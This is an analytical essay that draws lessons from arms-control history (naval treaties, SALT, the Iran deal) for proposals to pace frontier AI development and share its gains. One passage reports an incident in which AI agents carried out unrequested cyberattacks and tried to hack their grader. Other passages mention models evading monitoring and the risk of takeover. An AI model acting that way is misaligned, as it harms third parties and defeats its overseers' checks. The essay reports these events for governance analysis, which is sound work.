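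The failure before 1914 is a more serious problem for the theory. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships about as well as the powers of 1922 could, and the proposed naval holiday needed no inspectors. There were suspicions in 1909 about hidden preparations for building, and by 1914 Churchill wanted mutual inspections, but Germany refused mainly because it wanted a stronger fleet and a promise of British neutrality. The theory is better at explaining why some deals can't be monitored than why governments reject deals they could monitor.

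### Freezing missiles, tests and nuclear material

Satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 after a similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. The two superpowers agreed not to build more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years. They also limited missile submarines and their launchers.

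By the time of the 1972 freeze, the Soviet Union had increased its land-based intercontinental missiles from fewer than 300 in 1965 to about 1,500, while the United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967. The freeze therefore restrained the faster builder, although it left the Soviet Union with more launchers. In return, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year limited missile defences, where American technology was ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses that treaty to show how governments can pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same negotiation. Each superpower accepted a limit where it was ahead or growing faster, which is harder to arrange when one side leads in everything.

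SALT I's freeze on missile launchers held, but the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so the number of weapons kept growing. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles.

A later agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, did limit production with inspectors present. It banned missiles that were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators instead devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles at a missile factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

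Test bans mostly limit improvements to weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the United States carried out about two thirds of its tests after signing it, almost all underground. France and China, which were further behind, refused to join. This fits the argument in *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

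The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. A complete ban would let both countries keep what they had learned from testing, and the United States had learned much more.

A proposed treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in nuclear weapons, would stop all parties from adding to their stocks. Coe and Vaynman consider production relatively easy to monitor because it is slow and takes place at a few large sites. Turning the material into weapons is quicker and easier to hide. Yet negotiations have made almost no progress since the 1990s. Pakistan has blocked them because a ban that ignored existing stocks would preserve India's advantage.

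Suppose one country has 100 units of material and another has 50. If each added 10 units a year, the ratio between their stockpiles would fall from 2 to 1.33 after ten years. A production ban would keep it at 2. A follower that can match the leader's yearly output may therefore prefer an unrestricted buildup to a halt.

The 2015 agreement with Iran limited how quickly it could produce enough material for a bomb. That time is roughly

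time = enrichment work still needed/(number of centrifuges × output of each)

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent, so Iran would have had to do more enrichment to make a bomb. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, with others left idle or put to other uses. It also accepted limits on research into better centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

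Without the limits on research, better centrifuges could have undone much of this. If each machine became four times as productive, the year would shrink to three months with the same number of machines. The research limits also expired after about a decade, so the agreement delayed Iran's growth but did not permanently prevent it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of nuclear facilities but not routine inspections of military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits, and it later installed more advanced centrifuges. A new agreement could remove those machines, but Iran's engineers would still know how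 to build them.

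## How would a speed limit on AI progress work?

Several proposals from late 2026 would slow the research that produces better AI models, much as the nuclear agreement with Iran limited research into better centrifuges.

The best-known proposals come from Dario Amodei, whose own company, Anthropic, would have to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two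 for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as a company's employees and can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democracies would also agree to limit the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify.

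In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a specific speed limit. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The aim is to stop AI models from building their successors, generation after generation, without human involvement. Anthropic began with a 14-day experiment.

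Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

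### Why slow the feedback?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the estimated delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

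Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer waiting period is also generous, since it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

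A six-week delay in one pretraining run has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, and the run can use whatever the researchers discover. The company ends up close to where it would have been anyway. A waiting period, by contrast, delays every new model's contribution to research, and so also the later improvements that would have built on it. It still delays progress by less than the total waiting time, because older models keep doing research during each wait. With 14-day waits, six generations of models would wait a total of 12 weeks, but progress would be delayed by less than that.

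A simple model, which is not the AI Futures Project's, shows the effect on growth. Suppose that the pace of research depends only on the ability of the AI models doing it, and that their ability would grow at a continuous rate k without a wait. With a wait, today's research depends on models from one waiting period ago, which were less capable. The growth rate g then settles where

g = k × e^(−g × wait in years)

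| Yearly growth with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| 100% | 96% | 87% | 82% |
| 300% | 270% | 212% | 188% |
| 1,000% | 750% | 465% | 386% |

The wait barely affects slow growth but cuts the fastest growth by more than half, so it acts as a cap on the growth rate that tightens as growth accelerates. This may be why Lifland estimates a longer delay for white-collar work, which AI would automate after it had taken over AI research, when the feedback would be stronger.

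A wait also reduces the gap in growth rates. If a leader would grow at 300 percent a year and a follower at 100 percent, a 60-day wait for both narrows the gap from 200 percentage points to 125. Postponing a single training run does not change the gap.

The wait's effect depends largely on whether it also applies to a company's customers, a distinction that elifland and romeo (2026) draw in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. If it covers only internal use, a company that immediately releases a new model lets its rivals use it for research before its own staff can, which would help followers catch up. The company could prevent this by withholding the model from everyone, but it would lose sales.

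### Rationing computing power for research

A government could cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent of its computing power for this purpose.

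Such a company would lose more than three quarters of its research computing power at once. But the cap limits research to a share of the company's total computing power, so the permitted amount grows as the total grows. If the total doubled every year, research would regain its earlier computing power in about two years. The company could also sell the freed computing power to customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. Unless the government keeps lowering the cap, it works more like a large one-time setback than a lasting limit on growth.

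This fits the view of elifland and romeo, who expect a cap to slow AI progress immediately and a waiting period to have more lasting benefits. They slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine the two.

A company can become safer without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety research uses computing power that would have served customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model's baseline case, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If Gan is right, a company could greatly reduce the danger of accidents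 without giving up any growth, but this would not help rivals who fear the growth itself.

A cap on research also requires someone to check what each company does with its chips. The web version of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the report. Companies might still evade the cap by mislabeling capability research or running it on computers outside the log.

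Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap could secretly use 21 percent, or 40 percent more than its cap. Waiting periods need similar checks, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, because a company could obey the rule on monitored chips and break it on others.

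### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a limit on the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he wants developers to compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he suggests that companies agree not to cross a limit based on loss and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

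Each limit of this kind caps the level of ability, so a series of them would hold progress to a rate that depended on how quickly safety research reached each milestone.

Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2 and 1.5, so the second would reach a limit on loss per token first. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This seems solvable, since an independent body could compare models on the same text without counting tokens.

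Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's proposal but sees three drawbacks. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) summarizes these drawbacks.

One problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which rewards teach a model to solve problems or write code. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

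Companies could also make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity, another way to express loss, would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

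Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring the growth rate that worries rivals, but it is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic.

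Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies under a limit on loss could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues worry that a rival could steal this unused progress, or that a company could use it all at once when the limit ended. If better algorithms would have raised a model's ability at a continuously compounded rate of 100 percent a year, a company that broke the limit after a year could quickly make its model 2.7 times as capable.

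Other limits leave reserves too. A company under a research cap can switch its computers back to research, and one under a waiting period can start using its newest model. A country that broke a naval treaty gained little at first, because battleships were slow to build. An AI company that broke its limit could gain much more before its rivals could respond.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss as a start, especially if it also restricted research on better training algorithms. They think reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might be enough to automate AI research, in which case a limit on pretraining alone would come too late.

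### Whom would a limit bind?

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the wait to cost much. A company that was alone in accepting a much longer wait could lose its lead to its American rivals.

A law could bind all the actors. On November 19, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI. If the regulator took 18 months to start work,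 an actor with a growth gap of 100 percentage points would grow 4.5-fold relative to the others in the meantime.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may not restrain growth enough, since a company can use an unreleased model for research. California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced on December 7, addresses research directly. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would cap the share of computing power used for AI research, delay the use of new models in that research and possibly limit the speed of progress itself.

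The White House has taken more modest steps. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence calls for measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These steps don't slow developers down, but the evaluators and auditors could later help enforce a speed limit.

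Amodei also praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government recognize an accident that might otherwise look like an attack, but it would not limit either country's growth.

American limits alone would leave Chinese companies free to catch up. If those companies are seven months behind and keep their pace, a two-month American delay uses up less than a third of the lead, but a one-year delay uses up all of it. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, so he considers an agreement with China probably essential.

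Limits on American companies might slow China as well. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal, and worse algorithms to steal. Amodei would also keep export controls on chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

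Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases a similar argument on computing power. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines the speed of that research. Parrack considers an objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not.

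A research cap makes that objection more serious. If American companies devoted 15 percent of their computing power to capability research and Chinese companies devoted 64 percent, the American advantage in research computing power would shrink from ninefold to about twofold. If four equally large American companies worked separately while Chinese companies pooled theirs, each American company would have only about half as much as the Chinese project. A waiting period seems less risky in this respect. In the simple model, a 60-day wait slows a leader's growth from 300 percent a year to 212 percent, still well above the 100 percent of a follower that doesn't have to wait.

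Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He cites two plans for such a slowdown, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and another called Plan S. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Verified reports on how companies use their chips could help each country check that the other is keeping to the limit. But as Coe and Vaynman found for conventional weapons, monitoring may reveal too much. Detailed logs of computing jobs could expose military work or the methods that make the leader grow faster.

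### When would both sides prefer to stop?

A state might accept a moratorium out of self-interest, even if its rival had no way to punish it for racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates when this would happen in a model where a leader and a follower each choose to race to superintelligent AI or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a paused rival, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI.

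A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × rival's chance of winning − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × rival's chance of winning − 1

B measures how much racing helps, and a state's "chance of winning" means its chance when both states make the same choice. The table shows the lowest C at which each state would pause, using one of the paper's settings (W = 1 and B = 1.5).

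| Leader's chance of winning | Leader, if the follower pauses | Follower, if the leader pauses | Leader, even if the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | Always pauses | 3.7 | 1.0 |

When the two sides are equally capable, both would keep to a mutual pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would still race if it expected the other to race, so the pause depends on trust. When one side is far ahead, it would pause even if the other raced, so it needs much less trust.

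The follower then becomes the obstacle to an agreement. If it has a 10 percent chance of winning, racing against a paused leader raises that chance to 33 percent and adds only about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The paper calls this situation Subversion. This is awkward for a coalition that hopes to restrain a leader, because the weaker side's refusal may cause an agreement to fail.

The model holds the capability gap constant, but unequal growth would widen it. If C is 3, the follower will join a pause only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 77 percent. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach before the leader has pulled far ahead, even though the leader looks less threatening then.

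The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would raise C. Its evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But governments may care more than their citizens do about beating a rival. According to the paper, adding more states would probably also make a moratorium harder.

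The paper's model leaves out Amodei's preferred option of continuing to develop AI with more attention to safety. The paper suggests that this option might be rational only under very specific circumstances. Changing the prize could matter as much as changing the speed. If a safe loss were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning would join a pause at a C of 2.3 instead of 3.7.

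## Could the fast grower share its returns instead of being restrained?

A follower that expects a share of the leader's gains has less reason to race or attack. Sharing also leaves more total wealth than slowing the leader does, because a payment only moves wealth. Suppose a leader produces 20 units a year, growing at a continuous rate of 32 percent, and everyone else together produces 80, growing at 2 percent. The others could force the leader's growth down to 12 percent, or let it keep growing at 32 percent and take a tenth of its output.

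| After ten years | Leader's income | Others' income | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader grows freely and pays nothing | 491 | 98 | 17% |
| Leader slows to 12 percent | 66 | 98 | 60% |
| Leader grows freely and pays a tenth | 442 | 147 | 25% |

Both sides are richer if the fast grower pays the others than if it slows down. But the others' share is only a quarter with the payment, compared with a majority with the slowdown. As in the dispute over relative gains, the payment is better for the others only if the fast grower can't use its larger share against them.

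### Which claims keep their value?

The others could ask for a fixed sum, a fraction of the leader's output, or technology that raises their own growth. The table uses the same leader and gives the others' share of all income. The fixed payment is 2 units a year, a tenth of the leader's initial output. The shared technology cuts the growth gap from 30 points to 15.

| Year | Fixed payment | A tenth of the leader's output | Shared technology, no payment |
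|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| 10 | 17% | 25% | 47% |
| 20 | 1% | 11% | 17% |
| 40 | Almost nothing | 10% | 1% |

A fixed payment soon becomes trivial. A claim on a fraction f of the leader's output sets a floor, because

others' share of income = f + (1 − f) × others' share of output

Even if the others' own share of output falls to zero, they still receive f. For almost 24 years, shared technology leaves them better off than the tenth does, but it only postpones their decline unless it closes the gap completely.

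The floor also makes the others dependent on the leader, whose payments supply 91 percent of their income by year 20.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for a proportional claim. Before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, an AI company would promise to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The rate works like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's profits as a share of world output.

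| Profits as a share of world output | Rate within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 47% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that earns $5 trillion in profit when world output is $268 trillion owes about $488 billion. Because the rate rises as profits grow relative to world output, this claim on profits keeps up with compounding growth better than a constant fraction would. But a company that spends all its revenue on research may report no profit while it is growing fastest, and it would owe nothing until it slowed down. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies could use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

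The clause has to come early, while a windfall is still unlikely and the expected cost of promising to share it is low. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards has an expected cost to a company today of $649 million. At a 20 percent chance, the expected cost would be $13 billion.

OpenAI's history suggests that a company's promise to share its returns can change. It originally capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Dennis, Manning and colleagues noted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that OpenAI reportedly planned to drop this structure to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

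Governments could tax AI companies and send some of the money abroad, but they have been reluctant to give much away. In 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. A leading country that met the target exactly would guarantee everyone else 0.7 percent of its income.

Another option in their report is an international fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Its value would rise with the companies', and parliaments would not have to approve each payment. But the fund would have to keep buying shares to maintain its stakes. If a company increased its number of shares by a fifth every year and the fund bought none of the new ones, a 10 percent stake would shrink to 1.6 percent in a decade.

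### How much is faster catch-up worth?

Technology can be worth much more to poorer countries than aid. A 2026 estimate covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. It assumes that AI takes 15 years to automate the leading economies, raises their growth to about 18 percent a year, and has the same effect on poorer countries ten years later. By the end of the transition, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Each year cut from the delay is worth about $42.6 trillion today, or roughly $7,900 per person.

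These figures depend on a much larger acceleration than most economists expect. If it happens, even a generous payment looks small next to these figures. A payment of $488 billion a year forever is worth about $12 trillion at the 4 percent discount rate used in the estimate.

Free access to AI models would not be enough to remove the delay. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who earns $2,000 in Malawi. Poorer countries also have less capital and less reliable electricity. A leader that wanted them to catch up would probably have to help pay for power stations, data centers and machines. These are also harder to take back than access to a model, which the leader can end at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use the threat of ending access to make recipients follow its policies.

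### Why would a strong leader keep paying?

A promise to share future gains runs into the commitment problem, because the leader makes it while it needs the others' acceptance but would have to keep it after that need has passed. *Demonstrating Restraint* studies how the United States could convince its adversaries of a closely related promise, that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival.

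A large sacrifice made in advance would not convince the other powers that the fast grower will share its returns. A leader that planned to dominate everyone would gladly make the same sacrifice, since it would gain even more than a peaceful leader from avoiding an early war. A good reputation is not enough either, because governments change and power may change the people who hold it.

In the paper's simplest model, even an aggressive leader keeps its word if breaking it would cost at least as much as it would gain. The same reasoning gives a rough limit on sharing. Suppose the leader has become so large that the others' own output hardly matters, and that it would certainly win a fight. If it pays, it keeps 1 − f of everything. If it stops, it keeps 1 − d, where d is the fraction of all future income that the break would destroy. It therefore keeps paying only if

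f ≤ d

On this view, the leader's promise to share a tenth of its output is believable only if the others can make it lose at least a tenth of its future output for breaking the promise. Good intentions could lead it to share more, but the others can't count on them.

### Assets and factories in other countries

The leader could raise d by placing valuable assets with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the leader could wait until it got the assets back and then attack. The paper's most promising answer is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in other countries indefinitely and use them remotely, so that the hosts could seize or destroy them after a breach. A powerful leader might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the hosts at the same time as its main target.

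Making the loss large enough is harder. If the hosts destroy half of the leader's computing power, they set it back two years if that power doubles every two years, but only one month if it doubles every month. If growth eventually levels off and the leader values each year at 98 percent of the one before, these delays reduce the value of its future benefits by only about 4 percent and 0.2 percent. Neither loss would be enough to secure a payment of a tenth. A leader that cared mainly about the next few years would mind the loss more, but generally, the faster the leader grows, the less influence its assets abroad give the others.

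Factories abroad may give other countries more leverage, because the leader needs what the factories produce. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world notes that most factories are outside the United States, so each generation of robots could build the next one there. The essay also says American companies might buy up most of the world's physical capital. The profits would then go to those companies, but a host government could still seize a factory on its territory.

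Countries that control an essential input have similar influence. Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold lithography machines from the United States or sell them to China instead. They would have to make the threat before the United States learned to make its own machines. The threat is also dangerous because, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke argue, a state that depends on imports may go to war before its rivals can cut them off.

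The penalty could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a majority alone could not keep the sanctions lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. But Iran was much weaker than the states imposing the penalty, and a leader with most of the world's resources would have less to fear from sanctions.

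### Would joint ownership bind the leader?

Joint ownership would give other countries a right to the proceeds and some say in how the leader uses its technology. Many proposals are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member governments fund together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several such plans, including a Multinational AGI Consortium, and suggests that joint research could attract countries to a safety treaty.

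Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite system, as an additional model. The United States was far ahead in this technology in the early 1960s and could have built the system alone, but it chose to share the project, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Members received a return on their investment and free access to inventions and technical data.

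When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decisions required another 12.5 percent, so it needed some European support. The United States also promised to renegotiate later, expecting worse terms. It kept this promise, and from 1973 its votes could not exceed 40 percent.

Intelsat is encouraging because the United States gave up control that nobody could have taken from it. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realized that they lacked the technology. But the United States needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and its lead in satellites did not threaten anyone's survival. The arrangement lasted while the United States wanted something from the other members. After the Cold War it had less reason to support the organization,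 which became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's 2026 note adapts this model to AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and eight other founding members would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, half of it split equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

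The United States could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the finished model, so that no country could run it alone.

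These technical controls seem more important than the votes, because a government that had decided to break the treaty could ignore a vote. The controls would work only until the United States could copy the complete model or train another one in secret. Before then, even rules that favor the leader may help if they mean the leader would lose more by singling out a weaker member, as Monteiro and Debs argue about trade institutions.

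In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes using ordinary company shares instead of a new international body. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares in the leading AI companies, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Some shares could carry a thousand times as many votes as others, and perhaps only citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules could buy those shares.

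Bostrom's main argument for sharing returns through stock ownership is that property law is older and better tested than any treaty on AI. Wealthy and influential people in the leading country would also own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose confiscation. Foreign owners would therefore have allies inside the leading country, which a payment between governments would not give them. But an extremely profitable company that had put many people out of work would be a tempting target, and the government could take only the foreigners' shares. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China would probably still build their own AI, though perhaps with less urgency.

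### Paying a rival not to build

States can also pay an actor that has not yet become dangerous. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that could pay it not to. Suppose they divide 100 units of benefits a year. The first state gets 30 now and would get 50 with nuclear weapons, but building them would cost it the equivalent of 8 units a year. It will stay unarmed if it gets at least 42, and the rival would rather give up 42 than 50.

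In two other cases the rival gives up nothing. If building the weapons used 25 units a year, the extra 20 units would not justify it. The threat of war would deter the builder if the rival could get 60 units a year by attacking, since it would have only 50 left once the weapons were built.

The deal lasts because the rival knows that the other state would start building if the payments stopped. Both would then lose the 8 units they save by avoiding the weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) adds that the potential builder benefits when weapons are cheap enough to make its threat believable but expensive enough that it would rather not carry it out. The article counts Libya, South Korea and Australia among the successful cases.

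Compensating the leader in AI for slowing down would be very expensive because its growth earns money, whereas a nuclear weapons program costs money. In the example at the start of this section, slowing the leader from 32 to 12 percent costs it 424 units a year by year ten. In less than six years, full compensation would exceed the others' entire output.

The leader could more easily pay a follower not to race. The follower would save the cost of its own program, and its ability to restart would give the leader a reason to keep paying. But if the follower stops while the leader continues, its threat to restart soon weakens. The abstract of Spaniel's talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016) describes a similar problem, in which a state may build nuclear weapons because it expects to lose the ability later. A follower in AI might race now for the same reason.

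Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The agreement didn't cause the war, but Libya no longer had a program it could threaten to resume.

A deal that trades benefits for restraint can also fail if one side is suspected of building in secret. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. Spaniel's model, as Duck of Minerva notes, assumes that nobody can build in secret, which is particularly doubtful for AI research.

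### Income without control

An actor with a large income may still be unable to defend itself. Under the static model's majority rule, the others are safe from a growing leader only while they hold at least half of all resources. A claim to a share of the leader's output could guarantee this only if the share were half and the others turned it into military strength. A threatened actor in that model makes itself safe by raising another actor to exactly half of all resources, but under a sharing arrangement the leader would have to keep itself at half.

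A smaller share could be enough if the recipients could seriously damage an attacker. A country with nuclear weapons can make d very large, as long as AI does not give the leader a defense against them. Payments are therefore safest for actors that the leader already has reason to fear, and most poor countries are not among them.

A leader could try to make its AI models unsuitable for attack, for example by training them to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes this as a useful signal but very hard to turn into a guarantee. Rivals would have to check the models they knew about, rule out secret ones, and trust that today's models would not help build successors without the restriction. However, the paper suggests that modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are unsure whether the leader could or would dominate them.

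The other countries would be safer with computing power and models that they could use without the leader's permission, but a leader is least willing to give these to a rival. In Forethought's plan, the United States shares the kill switches and the encrypted model with eight close partners. Countries outside this group that stop training frontier models get cheap but restricted access, a small number of shares and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, but not as a founder.
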